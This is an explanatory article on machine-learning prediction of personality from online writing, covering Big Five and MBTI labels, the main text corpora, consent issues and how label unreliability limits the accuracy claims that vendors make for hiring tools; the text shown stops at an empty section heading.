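# Predicting Personality from Online Text with Machine Learning: Methods, Accuracy and Validity for Hiring

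## Personality traits, questionnaires and what a text classifier predicts

Text-based personality prediction uses machine learning to estimate a person's character from their writing. A program learns from texts whose writers already have a trait score or a personality type, usually from a questionnaire, and then assigns scores or types to new writers. The work draws on personality psychology and natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

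Suppose a vendor offers an employer software that reads an applicant's posts and returns "high conscientiousness, 90% accurate". That result helps with a hiring decision only if several conditions hold, and the accuracy figure bears on only a small part of them. "High" has to mean more than a score above an arbitrary cutoff. The 90% has to beat the accuracy of labeling everyone high, and it has to come from people and posts like this applicant's, with nothing in the text that reveals the answer. The score has to track conscientiousness rather than, say, age or education. The people it picks out also have to do the job better, by a margin that the employer could not get more cheaply by asking each applicant ten questions.

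### Traits and how a questionnaire measures them

A personality trait is a tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way across situations and over years, though a tidy person can still have a messy week. The Big Five, the standard model in personality research, describes people by their levels of five continuous traits: openness (curiosity, imagination, a taste for new experience), conscientiousness (order, responsibility, reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and consideration for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to feel distressed).

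Each of these traits is broad. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* by Soto and John (2017) divides conscientiousness into three narrower traits, called facets: organization, productiveness and responsibility. Two applicants with the same conscientiousness score may therefore differ in ways an employer would notice. For example, one may be tidy but miss deadlines, while the other is untidy but meets them.

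Questionnaires turn answers into scores by simple addition. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, offers a free 50-item Big Five questionnaire with ten items for each trait. Under IPIP's scoring rule, "very inaccurate" earns 1 point and "very accurate" earns 5, except on items that describe the opposite of the trait, where the points run the other way. An invented applicant might answer the conscientiousness items like this:

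| Item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Am always prepared | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Pay attention to details | Very accurate | 5 |
| Get chores done right away | Moderately inaccurate | 2 |
| Like order | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Follow a schedule | Neither | 3 |
| Am exacting in my work | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Leave my belongings around (reversed) | Moderately accurate | 2 |
| Make a mess of things (reversed) | Moderately inaccurate | 4 |
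| Often forget to put things back in their proper place (reversed) | Neither | 3 |
| Shirk my duties (reversed) | Very inaccurate | 5 |
| Total | | 36 |

Totals can range from 10 to 50. The reversed items reduce the effect of agreeing with everything. Someone who ticks "very accurate" ten times gets 34 here, instead of the 50 they would get without reversed items. Soto and John gave every scale in their questionnaire equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items, so someone who agrees with everything scores exactly in the middle.

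A total of 36 is hard to interpret without knowing what other people score, and the answers behind it already involve a comparison, because the IPIP instructions ask people to describe themselves in relation to others of the same sex and roughly the same age. People judge themselves by different standards, so two people with very different habits may tick the same box. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, illustrates this problem with one person who feels sociable after a single outing a month and another who takes daily company as the standard.

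### The MBTI and its types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is also a questionnaire, but its result is a category. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers began building it during the Second World War, basing it on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It classifies people as introverted or extraverted (I/E), intuitive or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). The four letters together give one of 16 types, such as INTJ.

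Most personality researchers reject this scheme, mainly because scores on each dimension cluster around the middle, where the test places its cutoff, instead of forming two distinct groups. On a 100-point scale cut at 50, people who score 49 and 51 get different letters although they are nearly alike, while people who score 51 and 95 get the same one. A small change in score on a retest can also change a person's type. The scheme has no counterpart to neuroticism, and the test's manual discourages using it to predict job success.

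Gjurković notes that the four MBTI dimensions correlate with four of the Big Five: I/E with extraversion, N/S with openness, F/T with agreeableness and J/P with conscientiousness. Critics mostly object to splitting each dimension into two categories. Text researchers still use types because people enjoy them and announce them online, so a researcher can collect thousands of declared types without giving out questionnaires.

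### Why writing might carry trait information

Papers on text classifiers often cite the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the differences between people that matter most in social life end up as words in the language. In 1884 Francis Galton searched a dictionary for such words and estimated that there were a thousand. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted nearly 18,000. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves on such adjectives and applied factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They repeatedly found five groups. The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces a second origin of the Big Five model to factor analyses of existing questionnaires, which yielded three dimensions and later two more.

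The lexical hypothesis concerns the vocabulary of a whole language. We can't tell from the existence of the English word "diligent" whether diligent people write differently from lazy ones. *Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) criticises researchers who confuse the hypothesis with the idea that people's writing reflects their personality, and points out that the analysis of spontaneous writing does not inherently overlap with the hypothesis. *Observer Bias*, a critique of the lexical tradition, makes the more basic objection that the method relates descriptions of behaviour to one another without examining the behaviour itself.

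There are some other reasons to think posts can reveal traits. People describe themselves outright ("I'm hopeless with deadlines"). They also write about what occupies them, which depends partly on their traits. Gjurković uses the psychologist David Funder's model of human judgement, which divides the inference into four steps. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, the evidence has to reach the judge, the judge has to notice it, and the judge has to weigh it correctly. The second step looks unreliable for the applicant's posts, because somebody who meets every deadline may post only about football.

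Individual words are weak cues to personality, so a text classifier has to combine a great many of them. Saeteros and colleagues compared word use in student essays by writers high and low on each trait. "Sorority" and "fun" were associated with extraversion, "family" with agreeableness, and swearing with low agreeableness. "Hope", "tonight" and "able" were among the leading words for high conscientiousness and "squirrel" for low, though the researchers saw no obvious link between these words and the trait. They also gave each word a z-score, which measures how far a difference stands out from chance. Only five of the listed words reached the usual threshold of about 2, and all five were associated with low openness.

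### Self-description and reputation

What a model predicts depends on the labels in its training data. A model trained on writers' own questionnaire answers learns to predict how they describe themselves, which Gjurković calls "automatic personality recognition". If the labels are ratings by friends, colleagues or strangers, the model learns to predict how others see the writers, which is called "automatic personality perception". The term "recognition" somewhat overstates what the method does, because it assumes that the self-description is true.

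People's ratings of their own personality agree only partly with their peers' ratings of them. Soto and John compared the two for 184 people and found correlations ranging from 0.42 for openness to 0.69 for extraversion, with 0.53 for conscientiousness (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). A text model that reproduced every self-rating exactly would therefore correlate at only 0.53 with the peers' ratings of conscientiousness in that sample. Within conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.56 for organization but only 0.32 for responsibility, arguably the facet employers care about most.

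Self-reports and peer ratings are both imperfect measures of personality. People adjust their answers towards what sounds good, and peers see only part of a person's life. But a manager who wants to know whether a new hire will be reliable is interested in behaviour that others will observe, whereas most text models learn from how people rate themselves.

### The statistical terms

*Correlation* (r) expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Take five people with questionnaire scores of 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42, to whom a model gives text scores of 33, 36, 32, 40 and 34. The formula is

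r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, here 34 and 35. The top line comes to 24 and the bottom to √(160 × 40) = 80, so r = 0.30. At that level the model puts the most conscientious of the five in third place. Squaring r gives the share of the differences in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, in this case 9%.

*Accuracy* is the share of people whom a classifier puts in the right category. It has to be compared with the *base rate*, the share of people in the most common category. If 90 of 100 applicants are "high" by the vendor's definition, a program that labels everyone "high" is 90% accurate. Researchers often avoid this problem with a median split, which divides people at the middle score so that half count as high on a trait and half as low. The base rate is then 50%, but, as with personality types, people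 with nearly the same score can end up in different categories. With a roughly even split, Saeteros and colleagues reached 60% accuracy for conscientiousness on student essays, and between 59% and 64% across the five traits. A vendor's 90% would be remarkable on a similar split.

*AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Suppose three conscientious people get text scores of 40, 36 and 31, and two unconscientious people get 35 and 30. The conscientious person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however uneven the classes are. On forum posts with MBTI labels, Saeteros and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.888 and an AUC of 0.735 for the N/S pair, in which one letter far outnumbers the other. On the evenly divided essays, accuracy and AUC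 for openness were nearly equal, at 0.637 and 0.640.

*Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are. If a hundred people fill in the ten conscientiousness items in March and again in April, and their two sets of totals correlate at 0.80, the test–retest reliability is 0.80. The items should also be consistent with one another, so that people who say they follow a schedule also tend to deny shirking their duties. Text scores need the same check. If scores from an applicant pool's January posts correlate at only 0.40 with scores from its February posts, the shortlist depends heavily on which month's posts were used.

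A score can be very reliable without measuring the trait it is named after. *Construct validity* is the evidence that it measures that trait and not something else. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same trait and much less with measures of different traits. The scales of Soto and John's questionnaire had average correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 with the matching scales of five other Big Five measures, and correlated at about 0.21 with the scales for other traits. If a text score for conscientiousness correlated at 0.30 with the questionnaire and at 0.50 with age, it would be better described as a measure of age.

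*Criterion validity* is the relation between a score and an outcome that matters, such as job performance. For example, if 30 of 50 new hires with high text scores become good performers, compared with 20 of 50 with low scores, the correlation is 0.20. That could be of some use to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it is a poor guide to any one of them, since 20 of the 50 high scorers do not perform well.

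### From student essays to language models

Modern work goes back to the 1990s, when the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King had students write for twenty minutes about whatever came to mind and compared the results with the students' questionnaire scores. Researchers then mainly used a program that counted a writer's words in fixed categories, such as emotion words or pronouns. In the mid-2000s computer scientists began training classifiers to predict personality scores from essays and blogs. Facebook posts later allowed much larger datasets. A 2013 collection known as myPersonality paired Big Five scores with the posts of some 75,000 users, compared with about 2,500 students for the essays. Researchers lost access to the collection in 2018.

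As access to Facebook data narrowed, many computer scientists turned to Twitter and web forums, where MBTI types were plentiful, and to neural networks that account for a word's context. Since 2023, large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT have let users estimate traits without their own training data. A user can paste in some posts and ask for an estimate, which is called zero-shot prediction. Researchers also use these models for narrower tasks. Gjurković, for instance, had them write statements typical of a trait, which his system then matched against Reddit posts. Checking whether a trait estimate is right still requires a set of writers whose traits have been measured in another way.

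## Choosing a corpus of labelled text

A labelled corpus for personality prediction is a collection of texts that pairs each writer's text with a trait score or a type. Such corpora are scarce because a website may hold posts by millions of people but none of their questionnaire answers, so most published results rely on the few corpora in the table below. The choice of corpus determines what sort of people and writing the model learns from and which answers count as correct. Most of the counts in the table come from Gjurković's overview of the field.

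| Corpus | Writers and setting | Label | People | Text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Undergraduates in a psychology study, 1997–2004 | Big Five questionnaire | About 2,470 (disputed) | About 2,470 essays | Public |
| myPersonality | Facebook users who took tests in an app | Big Five questionnaire | 74,941 | 15.4 million posts | Closed since about 2018 |
| myPersonality sample | As above | Big Five questionnaire | 250 | 10,000 posts | Public copies |
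| Twitter (Plank and Hovy) | English-language Twitter users | Declared MBTI type | 1,500 | 1.2 million tweets | Still in use in 2024 |
| TwiSty | Twitter users in six other languages | Declared MBTI type | 18,168 | 34 million tweets | Available |
| Kaggle PersonalityCafe | Members of a personality forum | Declared MBTI type | 8,675 | 430,000 posts | Public |
| MBTI9k | Reddit users | Declared MBTI type | 13,631 | 22.9 million comments | Released in 2018 |
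| PANDORA | Reddit users | Declared MBTI type (9,084 people); Big Five results reported in comments (1,608) | 10,288 | 17.6 million comments | Released to researchers |

### Essays and Facebook posts

The Essays corpus grew out of Pennebaker and King's work with student writing. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of zero-shot classification, reports that the average essay has 672 words. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) used a version with only a yes-or-no label for each trait.

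Sources disagree about how many students took part. Gjurković lists 2,467 authors for 2,467 texts, whereas *HyperPersona* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, gives 2,468 essays by just over 1,200 students. If the lower figure is right, many students wrote more than one essay, and a researcher who splits the essays at random will train and test on some of the same people. The students are also similar in age and education, so good results on this corpus are little evidence that a model would work for people of other ages and educational backgrounds.

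myPersonality had a far more varied membership. David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski built a Facebook app in which people took personality questionnaires, and many users agreed to share both their scores and their Facebook activity for research. The part of the collection still in circulation, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) notes, is a sample of 10,000 status updates by 250 people.

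Forty updates per person is not much text. Updates in the *LEX-EC* sample averaged about 17 words, so forty come to about 680 words, or roughly one student essay. *Digital Twins* cites evidence from Twitter that a highly stable trait estimate may take 200 tweets or 5,000 words.

The number of people is a more serious limit, since each person contributes only one set of scores however much they write. If a researcher tests a model on a fifth of the 250, and its predictions for those 50 people correlate at 0.30 with their questionnaire scores, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true correlations compatible with that result) runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the model could be nearly useless or surprisingly good. With a fifth of the 1,608 PANDORA users who have Big Five scores, the same correlation would give an interval from 0.20 to 0.40.

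### Declared types from Twitter and forums

Declared types are much easier to collect. Barbara Plank and Dirk Hovy subtitled their 2015 paper "how to get 1,500 personality tests in a week", although they collected people's statements about their types rather than test results. TwiSty, a 2016 corpus, contains declared types from Twitter users writing in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Some people who declare a type have taken only a free online quiz, or have read the sixteen descriptions and picked one.

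The Kaggle set is named after the data-sharing website that hosts it. Its authors are members of the PersonalityCafe forum, and each has 45 to 50 posts. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the forum as a place where people share their types and discuss health, behaviour and other subjects. Members often mention their own type in their posts, which makes a classifier's task artificially easy. Kong and Sokolova (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Label Classification of MBTI Types*, also found posts that broke off in mid-sentence. Removing these and filtering by length left them with 3,886 authors.

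Kong and Sokolova preferred to build their own corpus, taking up to 1,000 recent posts from the Reddit forum devoted to each personality type. This gave them 10,086 posts spread fairly evenly over the types. They labelled each post with its forum's type, but this label was wrong when, for instance, an INTP asked the ESFJ forum what ESFJs are like. They corrected such labels by hand and deleted posts whose author's type was unclear.

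Another way to label a corpus is to have readers judge the writers' personalities. In *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked three trained annotators to judge from the text the personality type of each of 286 writers in the Twitter, Kaggle and PANDORA sets. These labels record how writers come across to readers, not how they describe themselves, and 286 people are too few to train most models.

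### From Reddit comments to PANDORA's labels

Reddit is divided into many topical forums, called subreddits, where people write at length under pseudonyms. Gjurković and Šnajder first used it to build MBTI9k, a corpus labelled with users' declared MBTI types. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) then added Big Five scores and, for some users, age, gender and location.

The types come from flairs, short tags that users display in a subreddit. The researchers used search patterns to find flairs that named a type, and read the ambiguous ones themselves. They could not use "ENXJ", for example, because it leaves the thinking–feeling letter open. They also compared each person's flairs across subreddits and over time, and dropped anyone whose type was inconsistent. Some types were then very rare, with only 16 ESFJs and 23 ESTJs, so the researchers searched comments for statements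 such as "I am an ESFJ" and checked the results by hand. PANDORA still has only 29 ESFJs and 43 ESTJs.

Gjurković suspects that people who announce a type have more pronounced traits than most, which would make either-or labels less of a problem. But such a sample is a drawback for an employer, because many applicants are near the middle of each scale, and the procedure removes people who get INTJ one year and INTP the next.

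Big Five results were harder to collect, because people post their five scores in whatever format they like. For example, a user might write, "Openness 75, conscientiousness rock-bottom, extraversion 40, agreeableness 55, neuroticism 62." The researchers would have handled that comment as follows.

1. They searched for comments containing "agreeableness", "openness" and "extraversion", the three trait names that users were most likely to spell correctly.
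2. They looked at the post that the user was replying to. If it linked to an online test, they took that to be the test behind the scores.
3. They discarded the report if the link led to a service that predicts personality from text, such as Apply Magic Sauce or IBM's Watson Personality Insights. A model trained on such scores would learn to imitate another model, and agreement between the two would be no evidence about the person.
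4. They extracted the scores with search patterns written for each test, then checked every report by hand. The patterns were right for about 80% of reports, and the researchers entered the other 20% themselves. This gave them 1,027 users and 12 different tests.
5. For comments without a link, they trained a classifier to recognise the test from the way the results were written. It reached 81.4% on reports kept back for testing (on a measure called macro-F1, which gives each test equal weight). Repeating the extraction on these comments added 600 users.
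6. They converted the scores to percentiles, which give the share of a comparison group that scores lower.

The published total of 1,608 users is the sum of the 600 and the 1,008 whose reports trained the classifier, but it is inconsistent with the 1,027 given in the fourth step. Two websites, Truity and Understand Myself, supplied 646 of the reports for which the test is known.

The last step is less routine than it sounds, since a bare "75" may be a raw score or already a percentile. For raw scores from Truity and from HEXACO, a six-trait questionnaire, the researchers used figures on how all test-takers had scored. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they spread), the conversion is

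percentile = 100 × Φ((score − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Suppose the invented user's test has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. A raw openness score of 75 is then one standard deviation above the mean, which puts the user at the 84th percentile. On a site that reports percentiles, the same "75" would stay at 75. Verbal results went onto the scale in bands, with "average" covering 40 to 60 and "very low" 0 to 10, so "rock-bottom" would presumably end up somewhere under 10.

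Some test sites calculate percentiles by comparing a user with everyone who took the test there, while others use a group such as students, often adjusting for age and gender. Two people with the same percentile label may therefore have given quite different answers.

### Who is missing

Four introverted-intuitive types (INTP, INTJ, INFP and INFJ) make up 75% of PANDORA's users with a declared type, but about 11% of the US population in an estimate that Gjurković quotes. The three most common types in that estimate (ISFJ, ESFJ and ISTJ) account for 38% of Americans and less than 4% of PANDORA.

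The other MBTI corpora also overrepresent introverted and intuitive people. By Li and colleagues' class counts, 77% of the Kaggle authors are introverted and 86% are intuitive. The shares are 64% and 77% for Plank and Hovy's Twitter users, and 51% and 27% for the US population. A program that always answers "intuitive" would be correct for 86% of the Kaggle authors but only 27% of Americans. ESTJs make up an estimated 9% of the US population, or slightly less, but Kong and Sokolova's cleaned version of the Kaggle set has only 14 among its 3,886 authors, too few for a classifier to learn much about how ESTJs write.

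This skew comes from how people enter the corpora. To have a type label in PANDORA, a Reddit user must visit a subreddit about personality types and put their type in a flair. To have a Big Five label, they must take an online test and post their scores publicly. Users with Big Five labels are on average at the 63rd percentile for openness, the 40th for conscientiousness and the 37th for extraversion. The average age, among users who gave one, is about 26. Gjurković and colleagues say that the corpus does not represent the general population and may not represent Reddit either.

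A large job advertisement attracts different people, including many who have never heard of the MBTI and some who post nothing online. Researchers can partly correct the imbalance by giving rare groups more weight in training, but this does not help with people who are absent from the corpus.

The writing in these corpora also differs from what applicants write. The students had no reader to impress, Facebook users wrote for their friends, and Reddit users wrote for strangers who did not know their names. Applicants write cover letters and professional profiles under their own names for someone who will judge them. Gjurković remarks that people rarely raise personal matters on professional networks such as LinkedIn, and that those who do usually have a purpose. A Reddit user may admit to being bad with deadlines, but few people would do so in a cover letter. A tool that reads applicants'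 private social media accounts reduces this mismatch, though applicants may well edit their accounts once they know they are being read.

### Consent and access

The users of myPersonality had agreed to share their data for research, but the collection still closed around 2018, amid privacy concerns surrounding the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A political consultancy had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, mostly without their knowledge. The public copies of the 250-person sample stayed online, so someone in it who changed their mind today would have little chance of getting their posts removed from every copy.

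Gjurković and colleagues did not ask PANDORA's users for consent. They relied on a rule in the ethics code for psychological research that allows archival studies without consent if confidentiality is protected and disclosure would not endanger a person's finances, reputation or employability. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers remove a user's content on request. The employability condition is hard to reconcile with using the data for hiring. If an employer linked a pseudonymous account to an applicant, the applicant's neuroticism score and years of candid comments could lead the employer to reject them.

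Permission to use a corpus for research is also not permission to build a product on it. Yang and colleagues, who trained their model on the Kaggle and PANDORA sets, restrict their work to research use and prohibit using it to infer sensitive characteristics from public data. An employer can reasonably ask a vendor which corpus it trained its model on and under what terms.

Building another corpus like PANDORA would be difficult now. Reddit once let anyone download its data through a programming interface, but it now grants access case by case. Pushshift, the archive where Gjurković and Šnajder got PANDORA's comments, stopped offering open access in 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, forbids researchers to extract personal status updates.

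### Corpora from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies have gone back to recruiting people and giving them a questionnaire. The largest, *BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), uses 5,810 stream-of-consciousness essays that Pennebaker and colleagues collected from American undergraduates between 2015 and 2023. The students answered the 60 items of Soto and John's questionnaire, so the corpus has scores for facets such as responsibility as well as for the five traits. The researchers used software to replace names, places and dates with placeholders. The corpus is a better-labelled successor to the Essays corpus, but it has the same narrow range of writers. Le and colleagues doubt that it is sufficient as a benchmark, because three-quarters of the essays have fewer than 55 sentences and many of those sentences may be unrelated to the 60 items.

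*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) has a broader sample of 555 American adults aged 18 to 89, about half of them women. They gave written consent and took part in scripted interviews for studies of how people adjust to events such as illness or stress at work. Of these, 518 have usable Big Five scores, but the questionnaire had only ten items for all five traits, and the texts are transcripts of speech.

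The writing closest to an applicant's is probably in *Personality-Enhanced Social Recommendations in SAMI* (2025). Its corpus comes from 226 students on an online artificial intelligence course at Georgia Tech, who introduced themselves to their classmates in the course forum. They filled in a 44-item questionnaire for bonus points and consented to the use of their data in research. The university's privacy and intellectual property rules prevent the researchers from releasing the corpus, so outsiders cannot check results on it or compare other models with theirs.

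Researchers who need public data therefore keep using the old corpora. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists Essays, the Kaggle set and PANDORA among the representative datasets, and Cho and Cheong used all three in October 2026. Their copy of PANDORA came from a public mirror that lacked the author identifiers and covered 1,178 people with Big Five scores. They grouped the comments by person using the five trait scores, because each person in the corpus has a unique combination.

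## How much error the personality labels contain

Researchers train a text model on personality labels, then test it on more labels of the same kind. They count every mismatch as the model's mistake, although sometimes the label is wrong. The more often the labels are wrong, the lower the accuracy that even an excellent model can reach, and some advertised accuracies seem to exceed that limit.

### Four ways to label one writer

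Researchers usually get personality labels by asking people to fill out questionnaires about themselves. The answers draw on a person's whole life, including things nobody else sees, such as how nervous they were before a talk that went well. But the answers also depend on how well people know themselves. If someone has never noticed that they interrupt others, their agreeableness score will be too high.

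The researcher could instead use the "INTJ" in Ana's profile, but what it means depends on where she got it. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the MBTI, does not offer the genuine questionnaire free online. It also expects people to discuss their result and work out which type fits them best, so even an official type is partly the person's own choice. Collecting declared types automatically adds more errors. In *How to Obtain Reliable Labels for MBTI Classification from Texts?*, Štajner and Yenikent (2021) point out that a search for type names also finds people who only expect to be an ESFJ, or who are writing about someone else. Plank and Hovy searched Twitter for a type name together with the word "Briggs", while the TwiSty team checked each declaration by hand.

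Ana's friends or colleagues could rate her personality. They know whether she turns up on time, which she may misjudge, but they know less about her worries. Each of them also sees her in only a few settings. Text corpora seldom include such ratings because the researcher has to find a willing acquaintance for every writer.

Finally, annotators who have never met Ana could judge her from her posts alone. They have the same evidence as the model, so their labels help show how much of a trait is visible in the text. They will miss anything she doesn't write about, and they may mistake habits common on the forum for her own.

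### How consistent questionnaire scores are

Chance affects every questionnaire score. Someone who hesitates between "neither" and "moderately accurate" may tick one today and the other next month. Psychologists estimate this error from the agreement among the items (internal consistency) or from a retest. For the five scales of Soto and John's 60-item questionnaire, internal consistency averages about 0.87, and scores from tests about two months apart correlate at about 0.80. Real change also lowers the retest correlation. If Ana became much tidier between the two tests, her scores would lower it even if both were accurate.

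Many studies use a shorter questionnaire to save time. In *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, Rammstedt and John (2007) selected two items for each trait from a 44-item questionnaire to make the ten-item BFI-10. Scores on its scales correlate at about 0.83 on average with scores on the full scales, and at about 0.75 with scores on a retest. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) developed another ten-item measure and called it "somewhat inferior" to standard questionnaires, though adequate when time is very short.

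A retest makes a two-item scale look better than it is. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a scale with k similar items:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the typical correlation between two single items. If ten items have a reliability of 0.85, ρ is 0.36, and two such items would have a reliability of only 0.53. The retest correlation is higher because people answer the same two items twice. The BFI-10 measures conscientiousness by asking whether someone "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". A hard-working, thorough person who is always late and loses things would get a high score both times, and the error would not show up in the retest.

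### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

Random error adds spread to a set of scores without adding any real relation to other scores. It therefore lowers correlations, by an amount that psychologists calculate with the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of label × reliability of text score)

The true r is the correlation that error-free scores would have. The formula follows from the definition of reliability as the share of a score's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that does not come from error. On average, error leaves the numerator of the correlation formula unchanged but increases the standard deviations in the denominator, which lowers the observed correlation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.50, the label's reliability is 0.80 and the text score's is 0.60, the observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.35.

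Correcting for label error can also show how much of a weak result the labels explain. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, participants filled in the BFI-10 in the same session as their interview, and the paper lists the questionnaire's brevity as a limitation. The highest correlation for any of the five traits was 0.25, for conscientiousness. With a label reliability of 0.53 and a perfectly reliable text score, the true correlation would be 0.25 / √0.53, or 0.34, so the short questionnaire accounts for only a small part of the weak result.

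Error in the text score may lower the correlation more than error in the labels does. The researchers ran one of their models three times on the same transcripts and got practically identical conscientiousness scores. That doesn't show whether a second interview with the same person would give a similar score, which an employer would need to know. If scores from two interviews correlated at 0.50, the estimated true correlation would rise to 0.49. That would be encouraging for research, but an employer has to decide using the score with its errors.

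The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. This is doubtful when people talk and fill in a questionnaire on the same afternoon, since someone in a low mood may sound gloomy and also rate themselves as more neurotic than usual. Such shared errors raise the observed correlation.

Random error also explains only part of the disagreement between people and those who know them. Soto and John found a correlation of 0.53 between self-ratings and peer ratings of conscientiousness. If both kinds of rating had a reliability of 0.85, the correlation without random error would be only 0.53 / 0.85, or 0.62. The remaining disagreement arises because people see themselves differently from how their acquaintances see them, and a longer questionnaire would not remove it.

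### How often two high/low verdicts agree

Vendors and many papers report accuracy on high/low labels instead of a correlation. Either figure is easy to convert to the other if both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the researcher splits each set at its median.

Put both scores in standard units, so that the median is 0. If X is a person's first score and Y the second, then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z

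where Z is random variation unrelated to X. Now plot each person as a point, with X as the horizontal coordinate and Z as the vertical one. The points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The line X = 0 separates high from low on the first score, and the line Y = 0 does the same for the second. The two lines cross at the centre of the cloud at an angle of arccos(r). The verdicts differ only for people in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together hold arccos(r)/π of the cloud. Everyone else gets the same verdict twice, so

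share in agreement = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The table applies this formula to some of the correlations above and to Soto and John's other comparisons of self-ratings and peer ratings.

| Scores compared | r | Same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and a good retest | 0.85 | 82% |
| BFI-10 and its retest | 0.75 | 77% |
| Self and peer, extraversion | 0.69 | 74% |
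| Self and peer, conscientiousness | 0.53 | 68% |
| Self and peer, openness | 0.42 | 64% |
| Self and peer, responsibility facet | 0.32 | 60% |

Even with a retest correlation of 0.85, nearly one person in five changes from high to low or from low to high between sittings. A model could match the first sitting's labels slightly better than a second sitting does, because the second sitting has random errors of its own. If a model recovered everyone's error-free score, it would correlate with the first sitting at √0.85, or 0.92, and give the same high or low label for 87% of people. An accuracy of 97% would require a correlation of about 0.996, and so a label reliability of at least 0.99, which is well above that of personality questionnaires.

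Some claims of 97% could still be true, because the formula assumes an even split and many corpora are far from even. In the Kaggle set, 86% of people are intuitive, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that same split would agree for 76% of people by chance. The formula also assumes a bell curve. If people with pronounced traits are the most likely to post their type, as Gjurković suspects, few of those who post are near the cutoff and their verdicts will be more stable.

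Declared types raise a different problem, because they may have little to do with how someone would score today. A person who put "INTJ" in a profile years ago may have left it there even if a new test would give a different result. A model might predict that label very accurately from the interests and vocabulary of people who call themselves INTJs. Its accuracy could even exceed the limit that a questionnaire's reliability sets on predicting test scores. But the model would be predicting which group people identify with, so employers would learn much less about people's habits at work than they might expect from its accuracy.

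### MBTI types on retest

Estimates of how often people change type vary. A Salem Press reference article cites the manual for Form M, a version of the MBTI released in 1998, in which 65% of people got the same four letters when they retook the test after four weeks. The others kept three of the four, so about 91% of individual letters stayed the same. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes the psychologist David Pittenger, who wrote in 1993 that as many as half of people get a different type after five weeks. Form M didn't exist then, so the two figures partly describe different questionnaires.

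Pittenger's figure could arise even with well-written questions. If 84% of people keep any given letter, and the four letters change independently, then 0.84⁴, or about half, keep all four. By the median-split formula, a retest correlation of about 0.88 is enough for 84% to keep a letter. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, put the internal consistency of Form M's scales between 0.845 and 0.921, which is as good as most Big Five questionnaires. They found no retest studies outside the manual, although several had come out in the early 2000s. The scales seem reasonably consistent, and much of the instability comes from turning each score into a letter and then requiring all four letters to match.

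A text model that gets all four letters right for 80% of people would therefore reproduce their types more often than the official test did after a month. Such a result would be a good reason to check what other information the model could be using.

### What is lost by cutting a scale in two

The MBTI can produce continuous scores on its four scales as well as letters. Ross and Stricker were already analysing both in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales* (1962). *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989), a study of 468 people, found four fairly independent dimensions and no support for distinct types. But people rarely post their continuous scores, so a corpus of declared types has only the letters.

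Splitting normally distributed trait scores into "high" and "low" at the median multiplies their correlation with any other score by √(2/π), or about 0.80. A text score that correlates at 0.30 with full conscientiousness scores correlates at 0.24 with the high/low labels, so a researcher needs about 1.6 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting the relation. Splitting the text score at its median as well lowers the correlation to 0.19.

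Splitting scores at the median also hides which labels are doubtful. With a retest correlation of 0.85, someone who scores a tenth of a standard deviation above the median has a 56% chance of scoring high again, while someone a full standard deviation above it has a 95% chance. Both are labeled "high" in the training data, and the model is penalized equally for misclassifying either. About 38% of people score within half a standard deviation of the median, so this affects a large share of any ordinary group of applicants. If an employer had thirty applicants for three places, about fifteen would be labeled "high", and the label would not rank them.

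### What readers can tell from the text

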